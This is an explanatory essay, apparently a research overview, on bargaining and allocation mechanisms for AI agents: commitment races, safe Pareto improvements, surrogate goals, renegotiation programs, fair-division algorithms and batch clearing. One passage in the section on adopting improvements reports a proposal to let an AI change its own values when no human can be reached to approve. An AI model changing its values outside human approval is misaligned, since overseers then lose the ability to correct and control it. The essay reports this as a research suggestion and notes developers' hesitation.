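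### More than two agents

With three or more agents, reducing one agent's payoff may hurt another that has made no unfair demand. A commenter asked Yudkowsky how to handle this, and whether some agents should be allowed to get more than their fair share by making others worse off, but nobody in the discussion answered. Armstrong's variant has a similar gap, because the other agents may disagree about what an agent deserves. If it received the lowest of their estimates, any one of them could reduce its share to nothing without losing anything.

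Another commenter suggested that when two agents disagree, each should receive what the other thinks is fair, and an uninvolved agent should take whatever is left. If A and B disagree about the accelerator, agent C would get the 25 idle hours. A and B could likewise take the surplus from disputes they aren't part of, so all three would gain, and the arrangement wouldn't reward skewed claims. But C benefits when A and B disagree, and could bribe one of them to be unreasonable. The idea also fails for any deal that involves every agent, because no uninvolved agent is left to take the surplus.

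The ROSE value extends to larger groups by averaging over every order in which the agents could take the initiative. If the agents can make payments, this guarantees each of them at least what it could secure alone. An earlier attempt, which divided the agents into opposing teams, did not guarantee this. Its inventor gives the example of a house whose residents include a bomb, treated as a player that scores 0 if it explodes and −1 if it does not. Everyone would benefit if the other residents paid the bomb 1 point not to explode, but the team method gives it a payoff close to −1, so it would do better by exploding.

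Groups of agents can also make threats. Ray and Vohra (2024) extend the Nash solution to this case by treating a group's threat as a constraint on the final deal, rather than subtracting it from the members' payoffs as the Nash solution does with a disagreement point. If three agents would get 50 points each and two of them could leave and get 45 each, their threat has no effect on the deal.

### Misjudged payoffs and outside options

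A penalty deters unfair demands only if it leaves the side making them worse off. In Yudkowsky's example, a paperclip buyer demands an unfairly low price. Selling the buyer half as many paperclips at that price is not a penalty if a shop next door will sell the other half on the same terms.

Mistakes about outside options can therefore make unfair demands profitable. Suppose A demands 150 points and B, which considers 75 a fair share for A, accepts half the time. If A has an outside offer worth 60 points that B doesn't know about, A expects 105 points from making the demand but only 75 from accepting B's division. If B had known about the offer, it would have considered 120 points fair for A, because that division gives both agents equal gains. B would then have accepted the demand slightly less than two-thirds of the time, and A would have expected slightly less than 120 points from making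 it.

B can also misjudge what the hours are worth to A. Once B has settled on 25 hours as fair, the unit in which A measures value doesn't matter, because 50 hours are still worth twice as much as 25. But if A's job needs 50 hours and is worthless with fewer, B's fair division is worth nothing to A. Even a 50% chance of 50 hours is then better for A, so B's refusals will not deter A from demanding them.

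An agent can get around these rules completely by lying about its payoffs. If A understates what an hour is worth to it, B's own equal-gains criterion gives A more hours, and B accepts the deal as fair. Yudkowsky's rule removes much of the incentive to misstate one's criterion, but it leaves the incentive to misstate one's payoffs.

Even agents that know each other's payoffs can come into conflict if they can't see each other's demands clearly. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) studies a claimant that demands resources and a responder that sees the demand imperfectly before accepting or contesting it. Some conflict always occurs, and noisier observation makes it more likely. In repeated dealings, the responder can deter aggressive demands if the claimant also sees what the responder observed, but deterrence may be impossible if that observation is private. A mechanism should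 therefore keep a record that shows both agents what each demanded and what the other observed.

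## Making commitments that do not lock in conflict

A shared record of demands helps only agents that can still change their own. An agent that commits before reading the record may find that the other side has already committed to an incompatible demand. Software agents run this risk more often than people do, because they can commit in a millisecond but may need longer to verify what the other side has done.

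### Two demands for 60 hours

*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either learns that the demands are incompatible.

Suppose each agent can either wait or lock in a demand for 60 hours on the accelerator. If both wait, they get 50 hours each. If only one locks in, the other sees this and takes the remaining 40. If both lock in, the machine stands idle. Compared with waiting, locking in gains an agent 10 hours if the other waits and loses it 40 if the other locks in too. An agent therefore does better by locking in whenever it thinks the other has less than a one-in-five chance of doing so. Two agents that each expect to be first will both lock in and get nothing.

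Agents are more likely to make conflicting commitments when they hurry. Suppose verification takes 10 milliseconds and two agents each want 60 hours. Each locks in its demand at a random moment within one second, unless it has already seen the other's lock. They clash about 2% of the time. If both rush to lock in within the first 20 milliseconds, they clash 75% of the time. Clearing requests in batches removes the reward for being first, but two agents can still put incompatible demands into the same batch.

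An escape clause may not solve the problem. Suppose each AI commits to 60% unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni points out that an AI may expect others to exploit this clause by demanding a lot and waiting for it to back down. It would then prefer to commit unconditionally, which brings back the original problem.

### Programs that can read each other

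Letting agents read each other's code can prevent some conflicts and cause others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a principal can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both principals submit this program, the programs cooperate, and neither principal can gain by submitting a different one.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which the same ability leads to a clash. Two AI assistants must agree on a meeting time for their principals. Slot 1 gives the principals payoffs of 3 and 1, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives them 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, both principals get nothing.

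Suppose principal 2 will submit one of two programs. The stubborn one always picks slot 2. The flexible one picks slot 1 if the other program's code shows that it always picks slot 1, and otherwise picks slot 2. Principal 1 can be sure of 1 point by always picking slot 2. Always picking slot 1 earns 3 points against the flexible program, but only because that program reads the code and switches to slot 1. It earns nothing against the stubborn program, so it is the better choice if the chance that principal 2 submits the flexible program is more than one in three. If principal 2 reasons the same way, both submit stubborn programs that pick different slots, and the meeting never happens.

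### Making a clash cheaper

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer define it formally in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021; journal version 2022). They consider principals who leave a game to representatives and cannot predict how the representatives will play it.

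Call the original game Γ, the principals' payoffs *u*, and the outcome the representatives reach Π(Γ). The principals can instead tell their representatives to play a game Γˢ, which uses only some of the original actions and may score the outcomes differently. Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if, for every principal,

*u*(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ *u*(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

Both sides of the inequality use the principals' real payoffs, whatever scores the representatives were told to use.

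In their main example, two countries want the same desert. Each decides whether to demand it and whether to raise an army. A country with an army gets 5 against a country without one, which gets −5, so by default both raise armies. Their payoffs are then:

| | Country 2 demands | Country 2 refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Country 1 refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither country has an army, the payoffs are the same, except that when both make demands they get (1, 1) instead of a war. The countries can therefore tell their representatives not to raise an army, but to score clashing demands at −3 each, as if they still led to war. Each instruction must apply only if the other country gives the matching one, because otherwise a country could cheat and invade.

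The representatives now face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. When they would have gone to war, each country gets 1 instead of −3, and nothing else changes. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country demands the desert a quarter of the time, and the new instructions raise its average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The guarantee holds whatever that probability is, as long as representatives never choose an action that another action always beats and they play games with the same structure in the same way.

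The countries do not have to agree on who deserves the desert, and neither has to lower its demand. The new instructions do not favour any division of the land, and they are acceptable under any fairness criterion by which a gain for everyone is acceptable.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016 and a blog post by Tobias Baumann in 2017. The early version concerned threats. Suppose A threatens to jam the shared network, which would make each agent lose 30 points. B's principal could give B the *surrogate goal* of protecting an empty file, so that B responds to a threat to delete the file just as it would to the jamming threat. A would then rather threaten to delete the file, because it loses nothing by carrying out that threat. B gives in as often as before, but when it refuses, nobody loses 30 points.

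All this works only if the demands stay the same. Suppose the agents that can lock in 60 hours arrange to get 40 hours each, instead of none, when both lock in. For fixed demands, this is a clear improvement. But if one agent locks in, the other now gets 40 hours whether it waits or locks in too, so locking in no longer carries any risk. Both agents therefore lock in every time and get 40 hours each. Without the arrangement, in the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each would lock in a fifth of the time and average 48 hours, 8 more than with it.

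DiGiovanni discusses two conditions meant to prevent this. *Participation independence* requires an agent to make the same demand whether or not the other agent takes part in the improvement. *Foreknowledge independence* requires it to make the demand it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other would not take part. An agent can meet the first condition but fail the second. For example, it might demand 60% from everyone when it would have demanded only 50% if it had expected no protection from a clash.

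DiGiovanni leaves open whether the stricter condition is necessary, but the 8 lost hours are a good reason for a designer to aim for it. One way is to have the part of the agent that sets demands score every clash as if it left the machine idle, just as the countries' representatives still score their clashes as if they led to war.

### Renegotiation programs

Rewriting a representative's scores requires the other side to trust that it really uses them. DiGiovanni and colleagues avoid this by adding a second stage to each agent's program. A *renegotiation program* contains a default program, which makes the agent's usual demand, and a rule that replaces a bad outcome with one that is at least as good for both agents. It works as follows:

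1. It reads the other program. If that is not a renegotiation program, it simply runs its default.
2. Otherwise, it works out what would happen if the two defaults played each other.
3. It applies both agents' replacement rules to that outcome.
4. If both rules give the same replacement, it plays its part in that outcome. If not, it plays its part in the default outcome.

In the scheduling example, two stubborn defaults lead to no meeting. If both rules replace that outcome with slot 3, each principal gets 1 point instead of nothing. Each agent's demand remains as stubborn as before, and a program that refuses to renegotiate faces the same default.

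But the agents have to choose the same replacement, and they may disagree about that too. One agent might want every clash to end in slot 1, while the other might want slot 2. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the *selection problem*.

DiGiovanni and colleagues' solution lets each program specify a set of acceptable replacements, which can depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, a fixed selection rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. The agents have no reason to fight over the selection rule, because they can adjust their sets to reach the same result under any other rule.

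Each agent then adds fallback outcomes to its set. These give the other agent at most the payoff it would get at its own least preferred efficient outcome, so it has little reason to provoke a clash. The acceptance rules in the previous section limit a greedy agent's gains in a similar way. If both agents add their fallbacks, the sets must overlap, and each agent gets at least its payoff at its own least preferred efficient outcome. In symbols, if *E* is the set of efficient outcomes, agent *i* gets at least the smallest value of *uᵢ*(*a*) over all *a* in *E*. The pair of these minimum payoffs is called the *Pareto meet minimum*.

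The sets have to depend on the other program because if A always accepted the fallback, the selection rule might pick it even when B would have agreed to an outcome A prefers. A can avoid this by adding the fallback to its set only against programs with which it would otherwise do badly.

The guarantee assumes that the agents know each other's payoffs, read each other's programs exactly and submit their programs independently. If two programs give an agent the same expected payoff, the agent is assumed to pick the one that accepts more outcomes. Each agent must also believe that the other will not punish it for renegotiating or for adding the fallbacks. DiGiovanni and colleagues defend this last assumption by arguing that the fallbacks give the other agent nothing to gain by making the first agent worse off.

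DiGiovanni credits Lukas Finnveden with finding a flaw in that defence. The programs offer the fallback to any agent that uses the same kind of program, however greedily it renegotiates, so a greedy agent risks little if the talks fail. The likely repair is to offer the fallback only to agents that do not exploit it, but DiGiovanni has yet to confirm formally that this works. Until then, a designer should rely on the guarantee only with independent reason to believe that agents will not become greedier in response to it.

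### What the guarantee is worth

For the accelerator, the efficient outcomes range from (0, 100) to (180, 40). A's least preferred efficient outcome gives A 0 points, and B's gives B 40. The guarantee is therefore 0 points for A and 40 for B, even if their demands differ by only one hour, because it depends on every efficient division, not just the two that the agents propose.

DiGiovanni says the result leaves no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands. This is accurate if each agent demands its best efficient outcome. If A demands only 50 hours, B would get 50 points by conceding, which is 10 more than B is guaranteed.

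A designer can raise the minimum payoffs by limiting the divisions that agents may propose. The table shows the resulting guaranteed minimums, assuming the agents can still fall back on leaving hours idle.

| Hours that A may receive | Disagreement covered | Minimum payoffs (A, B) | Idle hours at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 60 | any | (0, 40) | 60 |
| 25 to 60 | equal gains against utilitarian | (75, 40) | 35 |
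| 37.5 to 50 | Kalai-Smorodinsky against Nash | (112.5, 50) | 12.5 |

For the narrow disagreement in the last row, the guarantee removes most of the danger, since even the worst case uses 87.5 of the 100 hours. For the wide disagreement, more than a third of the hours may go unused. The agents also have to accept the range beforehand, and each gains by excluding the divisions it likes least. If their principals trust each other enough to choose a narrow range, they have already settled much of their dispute.

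DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that adding rounds of renegotiation to recover the idle hours can't raise the guaranteed minimum, even if each round has to make both agents better off. They prove this by finding beliefs under which both agents make only tiny concessions.

Suppose the middle row plays out over ten rounds. A expects B to keep conceding, so that by the last round A can have 177 points as long as B gets 41. A therefore raises what it lets B have by 0.1 points each round, from 40 to 41. Offering less would probably leave A short of the final deal it expects, and offering more would gain it nothing. B likewise expects A to keep conceding, so that B ends up with 74 points if it lets A have 78. B therefore raises A's limit by 0.3 points each round.

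Both agents gain in every round, yet they finish at (78, 41) with 33 hours idle. The same argument works with smaller concessions and any fixed number of rounds, so no higher minimum holds for all the beliefs the theorem allows. Agents with more accurate beliefs could do much better, but a designer cannot guarantee they will.

### Commitments that others can check afterwards

Renegotiation programs need source code that both sides can read. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for safe improvements based on promises that an observer can check by watching what the players do. Courts or reputation could then enforce these promises without anyone inspecting how an agent thinks.

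Their main tool is a *token game*, in which the players choose moves that mean nothing by themselves. The players first agree which real actions, or which lottery over real actions, will follow each combination of moves. They then choose their moves secretly and reveal them together. Cryptography can keep the moves secret until both players have chosen, and can also produce a coin flip that neither player controls.

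In one example, two countries dispute a newly ice-free seaway. By default, each claims the disputed part, either by announcement or by sending its navy. Two announcements pay 2 each, a navy against an announcement pays 5 and 0, and two navies pay −10 each. The token game turns every payoff *v* into 0.6*v* + 2, so 5 stays at 5, 2 becomes 3.2, 0 becomes 2 and −10 becomes −4. (The paper's own table gives −5.5 for the last figure, which does not fit the formula. The countries can reach −4 by flipping a coin between two announcements and two navies.)

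The extra value comes from outcomes the countries would not reach on their own. If both claimed the whole seaway, one with its navy and the other by announcement, they would get 8 and −1. A lottery that favours one country this way two times in three, and the other one time in three, gives them 5 and 2 on average. All the payoffs change by the same formula, so the countries have the same reasons as before to be bold or cautious.

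The time a computer needs to find such an improvement depends heavily on what the players can promise.

| Promise | Difficulty of finding a safe improvement |
|---|---|
| Never to use certain actions | NP-complete |
| To follow a token game that may use lotteries | polynomial time |
| To follow a token game without lotteries | polynomial time for a fixed number of players, slightly slower in general |
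| One player acts on a function of its default choice | NP-hard |
| All players act on a function of their default choices | polynomial time |

Polynomial-time methods stay manageable as games grow, but none is known for NP-complete or NP-hard problems. Even checking whether a proposed ban on actions is a safe improvement is as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure. Oesterheld and Conitzer also found an NP-complete problem when the principals change their representatives' actions and scores. Token games and joint promises based on default choices are therefore the practical options for fast agents.

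Token games do not help with the accelerator. A token game has to rescale each player's payoffs by a straight-line formula to keep the players' incentives the same. If A gives in, the agents might get (75, 75), and if B gives in, (180, 40). Both outcomes are efficient, so the rescaling must leave both unchanged. A straight line that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves every payoff unchanged, so the agents still get 0 when the machine sits idle. Joint promises based on default choices avoid this problem because they can change only the payoffs from a clash. But each agent must be able to prove what it would have done by default.

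Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add money to token games. One of their schemes involves an outside bettor. Suppose two drivers each choose to dare or swerve. If both dare, they get −9 each, and every other outcome has a total of 6. They agree to settle the matter with tokens and to sell the bettor a security that pays 24 if both tokens are "dare". In that case, the drivers actually swerve, earn 6 between them, pay the bettor 24 and end up with −9 each. Their incentives are unchanged, but they keep the money from selling the security.

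A bettor who expects each driver to dare one time in six will value the security at 24/36, or two-thirds of a point. If the bettor pays that much and is right about the drivers, their average total rises from 5⅓ to 6, the highest possible. The scheme requires that the bettor can't influence the drivers and that the drivers make no commitments before the sale, since they could use those commitments to make a crash more likely and raise the price.

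Allowing payments between the players made token games much more effective in tests on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 to 9 actions per player. It also tended to make it harder to bargain over which improvement to choose, because the players can divide the gains in more ways.

### Getting agents to adopt an improvement

An improvement that benefits everyone can still fail because an agent expects to lose by offering it. DiGiovanni identifies three such worries. Agents that accept the improvement may bargain harder because a clash harms them less. Agents that reject it may bargain harder against anyone known to accept it. And different agents may insist on different improvements. The 2024 theorem addresses all three, but it assumes that the agents commit independently, and an agent that moves first may be able to influence what the other commits to.

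An early agent might also lock its successors into a crude demand with no renegotiation stage, and a developer could do the same by accident. DiGiovanni's example is a rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval, which would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal when no human can be reached. The agenda suggests an exception for that case. Many developers will reasonably hesitate to let an AI decide when it may change its own values. An agent that divides computing time doesn't need such an exception, because its principal can write the renegotiation stage into its bargaining program without changing its values.

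Timing matters especially for surrogate goals. If B adopts its surrogate goal before choosing its demands, it still has something to lose when A makes a threat, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. If B chooses its demands first, it can do so knowing that threats against it will soon be harmless. A designer should therefore fix the fallback, and how agents must score a clash, before accepting any demands.

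DiGiovanni reports anecdotally that current AI models mostly reason poorly about these ideas, even with plenty of background material. The Center plans to test when models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones. For now, it seems unwise to let agents invent their own commitments during a negotiation.

### When commitment selects the criterion

The locked demands discussed so far either could not be withdrawn or, with the escape clause, could be withdrawn without penalty. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, studies the cases in between. Two bargainers announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each can stick to its own or accept the other's offer, but backing down carries a penalty that grows with the amount conceded. If both stick, they try again in the next period, when a deal is worth less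 to them.

A demand is believable because backing down from it would hurt the bargainer who made it. But a very large demand can fail because it leaves the other side so little that refusing becomes the better choice. In some equilibria, bargainers start with extreme demands and soften them over time, which delays agreement. Dutta focuses on bargainers who know each other well and avoid delays that both would rather skip, so they agree immediately.

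As backing down becomes very expensive, only one division survives. It is *Kalai's proportional solution*, the efficient allocation at which the agents' gains stand in a fixed ratio. Equal gains is the special case in which that ratio is 1. If *k* is an agent's cost in points for each hour it concedes, and δ is the fraction of a deal's value that remains after one period's delay, the ratio works out as

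A's gain / B's gain = [*k*_A / (1 − δ_A)] / [*k*_B / (1 − δ_B)].

An agent therefore gets more if it is more patient or loses more points by backing down. On the accelerator, two equally patient agents with the same point penalty for each hour they concede will agree on 25 hours for A, the equal-gains division. If the penalties are equal but a deal loses 1% of its value to A and 2% of its value to B each period, A gets 40 hours and twice B's gain. If they are equally patient but A's penalty is three times B's, A gets 50 hours, the same as under the Nash solution.

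By contrast, Dutta notes that haggling by turns still leads to the Nash solution in some models that add commitments. A platform that sets the penalties for withdrawing a demand may therefore be choosing a fairness criterion, even if there is nothing about fairness in its rules. A flat penalty of 100 points per hour would favour equal gains between equally patient agents. A penalty of 100 times what an hour is worth to each agent would give A 50 hours, because an hour is worth three times as much to A.

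## Computing and running the mechanism at machine speed

Shortcuts that save time can select a fairness criterion without anyone intending it, as can penalties for withdrawing a demand. A mechanism for fast agents must group requests to consider together and compute a division before a deadline. Its operators must settle in advance most of what they would otherwise decide case by case. Each of these choices can move hours from one agent to another.

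### What a computer can work out in time

For divisible goods, all four criteria are quick to compute. Dividing the accelerator takes one line of arithmetic per criterion. With many agents and goods, the utilitarian, equal-gains and Kalai-Smorodinsky divisions become linear programs, and the Nash solution becomes a convex program. Standard software usually solves both within seconds.

Indivisible goods are much harder to allocate. If each of 20 servers can go to any of five agents, there are 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, possible allocations. A program that checks a billion allocations a second would need 26 hours to check them all, and each extra server multiplies that time by five. Even reporting preferences can take too long. Mishra and colleagues point out that with 30 items, an agent would have to value more than a billion bundles. Researchers therefore usually assume that values are *additive*,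 so a bundle is worth the sum of its items and an agent reports one number per item.

With additive values, the utilitarian criterion stays easy to compute, because the program can give each server to the agent that values it most. This method fails when payoffs are capped, as A's is at 180 points. *Improved Hardness Results for Nash Social Welfare, Budgeted Allocation and GAP* (Viswanathan, 2026) studies this capped problem, which is NP-hard. Finding the Nash solution is NP-hard even if all agents value the items identically, according to *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* (2026). With two such agents, the product is largest when the items' total value is split as equally as possible, and finding that split is hard when there are many items.

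For small problems, a program can still find the exact answer by adding one agent at a time. For every set of servers, it stores the best score that the first two agents can reach with that set, then uses the stored scores to add the third agent, and so on. With 20 servers and five agents, this takes about 10 billion steps, or 10 seconds instead of 26 hours. The method works whether the goal is to maximize the product of the agents' payoffs or the payoff of the worst-off agent. But each extra server triples the work, so 40 servers would take more than a thousand years.

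Larger problems need approximation methods. A method with an approximation factor of 2 always reaches at least half of the best possible score. For the Nash solution, the score is the geometric mean of the payoffs, which is the square root of their product when there are two agents.

| Criterion, with indivisible goods and additive values | Best guaranteed factor | Factor that is NP-hard to beat |
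|---|---|---|
| Largest total, no caps | exact | none |
| Largest total, capped payoffs | just under 1.33 | 1.067 |
| Largest product (Nash) | just under 1.45 | 1.069 |
| Highest worst-off payoff | no fixed factor known | 2 |

The best known approximation factor for Nash social welfare stayed at e^(1/e) for more than eight years, until *A Better-than-e^(1/e) Approximation Algorithm for Nash Social Welfare* (Viswanathan, 2026) lowered it. *Easier, but Not Easy* (2026) reports Viswanathan's estimate that the improvement is about 10⁻⁸⁰, which is too small to make a practical difference in scheduling.

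The worst-off payoff is the hardest of these scores to approximate. *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a method whose approximation factor grows with the square root of the number of agents, so it doubles between 25 agents and 100. Older methods do better unless the number of items is enormous, but their running time rises steeply as the guarantee tightens. *Scheduling Problems with Constrained Rejections* (2025) proves that even if a few agents can be abandoned, it can be NP-hard to bring the rest close to a payoff that all of the agents could have had.

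*Cycle Cancellation for Submodular Fractional Allocations and Applications* (2025) cites a guarantee that every agent gets at least the highest possible payoff for the worst-off agent, minus the value of the most valuable item. If that highest possible payoff is 100 and no item is worth more than 2, everyone gets at least 98. Smaller items make the guarantee stronger, so a designer who wants to maximize the worst-off agent's payoff should lease servers by the hour instead of by the month.

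When a bundle may be worth less than the sum of its parts, Chen and colleagues' guarantee for the weighted Nash solution weakens as the entitlement weights become more unequal. With the weights of 0.3 and 0.7 used earlier for A and B, it worsens by only about 4%. If one agent in a large group holds nearly all the weight, it worsens by a factor of about the square root of the number of agents.

### When a shortcut picks the criterion

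An approximation guarantee can be so loose that divisions based on different criteria all meet it. On the accelerator, a factor of 1.45 for the Nash solution allows any division that gives A between about 14 and 60 hours. All four standard divisions fall in that range, so a program could return the equal-gains division and still meet its guarantee for the Nash solution.

The same problem remains with tighter tolerances. Suppose a program moves one hour at a time and stops as soon as its score is within 5% of the best. If it starts from the utilitarian division, it stops at once and gives A 60 hours, but if it starts from equal gains, it raises A's share from 25 hours to 35 and stops there. Such a program is unnecessary for one accelerator, where the exact answer is easy to find. But programs for large sets of servers often search from a starting allocation until time runs out, so whoever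 chooses that allocation also determines much of the result.

Approximation can also lose the properties that made a criterion attractive. The exact Nash solution is envy-free up to one good, but an approximate one may not be. If two agents want four identical servers, a 3–1 split reaches 87% of the best geometric mean, well within the factor of 1.45. But the agent with one server would still envy the other even if the other lost one of its three.

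Some methods contain a fairness judgement in their definitions. *Distributed Santa Claus via Global Rounding* (2026) describes a common approach to maximizing the worst-off agent's payoff. The approach guesses a target payoff and treats an agent as satisfied once it holds one item worth at least the target divided by a chosen factor. With a target of 100 and a factor of 4, an agent holding an item worth 25 has no further claim. This is reasonable in a proof, but a principal who asked for the highest worst-off payoff may not accept it as a policy.

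The product also fails when there are fewer goods than agents. If five agents want four servers, at least one agent gets nothing, so the product is zero for every allocation and the program cannot use it to choose between them. The designer should decide beforehand how to handle this case, for example by first maximising the number of agents that receive something.

A designer can avoid most of these problems by using exact methods on small sets of goods, and by publishing the starting point and stopping rule of any approximation along with the fairness criterion. Checking an allocation is much easier than finding one. With five agents, testing for envy-freeness up to one good takes only 20 comparisons between bundles.

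*Randomized Strategyproof Mechanisms with Best of Both Worlds Fairness and Efficiency* (Sun and Chen, 2024) instead replaces a division into fractions with a lottery over whole allocations, where each fraction becomes an agent's chance of getting the item. The program can then solve the easy, divisible problem and draw the winners, although a single draw can be very unequal.

Computing an allocation quickly does not help if agents misreport their preferences. Sun and Chen cite proofs that, without payments, no strategy-proof mechanism can always maximise the worse-off agent's payoff, and no deterministic strategy-proof mechanism can guarantee envy-freeness up to one good, even for two agents and five items. Both guarantees become possible if agents only say yes or no to each item and value every item they want equally. Maximising the product of the agents' payoffs with a fixed tie-breaking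 rule is then strategy-proof, even against groups of agents. Yes-or-no reports are also quick to process, but they don't let an agent show that one server is worth three times as much to it as another.

### Batches instead of a race

Many systems avoid all this computation by serving whoever asks first. Suppose A's request arrives 2 milliseconds after the 100 hours become available, and B's arrives after 5. A takes its 60 hours and B gets the other 40. If B buys a faster connection and arrives first, B takes all 100 and A gets nothing. Being first is worth 180 points to A and 60 to B, so both have reason to spend money on speed, even though this creates no extra computing time.

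Stock exchanges have the same problem. When news changes what a share is worth, the fastest traders can buy or sell at old quotes before the traders who posted them can withdraw them, which is known as *sniping*. In 2015, the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed *frequent batch auctions* as a remedy. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that the exchange collects orders for a short interval, treats them as simultaneous and clears them together at one price. If too many orders compete at that price, each gets a proportional share. Traders gain nothing by arriving a microsecond earlier within the interval, so they have to compete on price.

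Cboe Europe and Deutsche Börse's Xetra run periodic auctions alongside ordinary trading. The American exchange IEX instead delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds.

Batching still gives the faster agent a small advantage at the end of each interval. With intervals of 100 milliseconds, A catches a batch that B misses only if the hours become available between 5 and 2 milliseconds before the close, which happens about 3% of the time. With intervals of 10 milliseconds, it happens 30% of the time. A designer can remove this advantage by announcing the hours at least one interval before the batch closes.

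Longer batch intervals also have drawbacks. In a market, prices go out of date. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) adds that traders must wait and may not get what they asked for, so those who lose little by waiting may hold back until a later batch. *Latency-Aware Resource Allocation over Heterogeneous Networks* (2026) separates computing time from the total delay, which includes waiting for the batch to close. Its tests compare batching with immediate clearing, equalised delays and a common deadline.

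For indivisible goods, longer batches can also make the computation too slow. If servers become available at a steady rate, doubling the interval might raise the number of servers in a batch from 10 to 20. The exact method for five agents would then take 10 seconds instead of 0.2 milliseconds. Computing time and waiting time therefore both limit how long a batch can be.

Batching determines which requests the mechanism considers together, but the mechanism still needs a criterion for dividing the goods among them. Proportional shares give A 37.5 hours if it claims the 60 it can use, but 50 if it exaggerates and matches B's claim of 100. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* assumes random priority within a batch, which would give A either 60 hours or none, and 30 on average. A uniform-price auction in dollars would give A 60 hours because it can pay up to 3 dollars an hour. A designer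 who copies batch clearing from finance should replace its sharing rule with the criterion the agents accepted.

Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, apply the idea to markets of AI agents. They argue that agents will learn whatever the matching rules reward, including speed, strategic delay and manipulation of priority, so designers should correct the rules as well as the agents. They recommend writing the rules in a formal language that lets designers prove, for example, that every trade respects the stated priority. This is sensible for allocation software, which is small enough to specify exactly. But they report no experiments, and a proof about priority does not establish how agents will behave. They also concede that batching loses some of the continuous price discovery of ordinary trading.

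Agents built on language models can bring back the race for speed by favouring whatever reaches them first. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which agents bought from competing businesses. The agents ran on 2025 models and accepted the first proposal they received 60–100% of the time, which gave fast responders a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

More recent tests of how models choose from lists have had mixed results. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, gave 28 models thousands of hotel choices. Five small or older models picked the first hotel listed at least 88% of the time, while more capable ones compared prices and quality. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), models chose the first of two identical tools about 72 percentage points more often than the second, although Claude favoured the second. The mechanism should therefore deliver all the proposals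 in a batch together, in a random order drawn separately for each agent.

Principals may also try to save time by using a smaller model, but Kireyev's results suggest that this can change what an agent requests. At a nightly rate of $250, GPT-5.4 would pay about $107 for one more point of review score, its Mini version $222 and its Nano version $500. Those amounts depend on how the test presents the choice, but the models ranked in the same order under other formats. A principal who switches to a faster model should recheck the agent's reported values.

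### Rules that a network learns

A neural network can return an allocation in milliseconds because the slow step, training, happens beforehand. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews this approach. The designer chooses a score for the mechanism, such as revenue or votes, simulates agents that respond to it, and trains the network to adjust its allocation rule to raise the score. The simulated agents usually adapt quickly to each version of the rule, while the rule changes slowly. If both changed at the same speed, the rule would keep fitting behaviour that the agents had already abandoned.

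In one experiment, four players received coins each round and decided how many to put into a common fund, which grew by a fixed multiple before the mechanism paid it out. One player received 10 coins a round, and the other three received equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins. Equal payouts encouraged players to live off one another's contributions, and the fund collapsed. Payouts in proportion to contributions kept people contributing, but when endowments were unequal, they widened the gap between players and were unpopular with the poorer majority.

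The researchers recorded people playing under hand-written rules and trained networks to imitate their play and their votes. They then trained a mechanism to win the votes of these simulated players and tested it on new people, each of whom played under two mechanisms and voted for one. The learned mechanism won more votes than the hand-written rules and than human players who took the role of the mechanism.

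The learned mechanism paid players mainly according to the fraction of their coins that they contributed. Suppose the richest player puts in 5 of 10 coins, each of the three others puts in both of its 2 coins, and the fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. Equal payouts would return 4.4 coins to everyone. Payouts in proportion to contributions would return 8 to the richest player and 3.2 to each of the others. Payouts by fraction would return about 2.5 to the richest player and 5 to each of the others. The mechanism also withheld money from players who contributed a small fraction, which encouraged everyone to give at least half.

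These votes show that the rule was popular, but the choice to maximise votes had already decided much of what would count as fair. Three of the four voters were poorer than the fourth, so a mechanism designed to win a majority gains few votes by treating the richest player better than is needed to keep that player contributing. Tacchetti and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority". A later method also maximised votes, but it started from a random rule and improved it over about seven rounds of human voting, so it didn't need hand-written rules to compete against.

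Another project trained a tax policy to maximise total income multiplied by equality in a simulated economy. The policy set rates that few governments would consider, above 50% at every income level and as high as 80% for people with lower incomes.

On the accelerator, the result of training with the same objective would depend on how the code scales the Gini coefficient. Let equality be 1 minus this coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that researchers sometimes rescale so that it equals 1 when one person has everything. With the rescaled version and two agents, total payoff times equality is always twice the worse-off agent's payoff, so training would lead to equal gains and 25 hours for A. Without the rescaling, every division that gives A between 25 and 60 hours scores exactly 150, so the result could depend on the network's random starting point.

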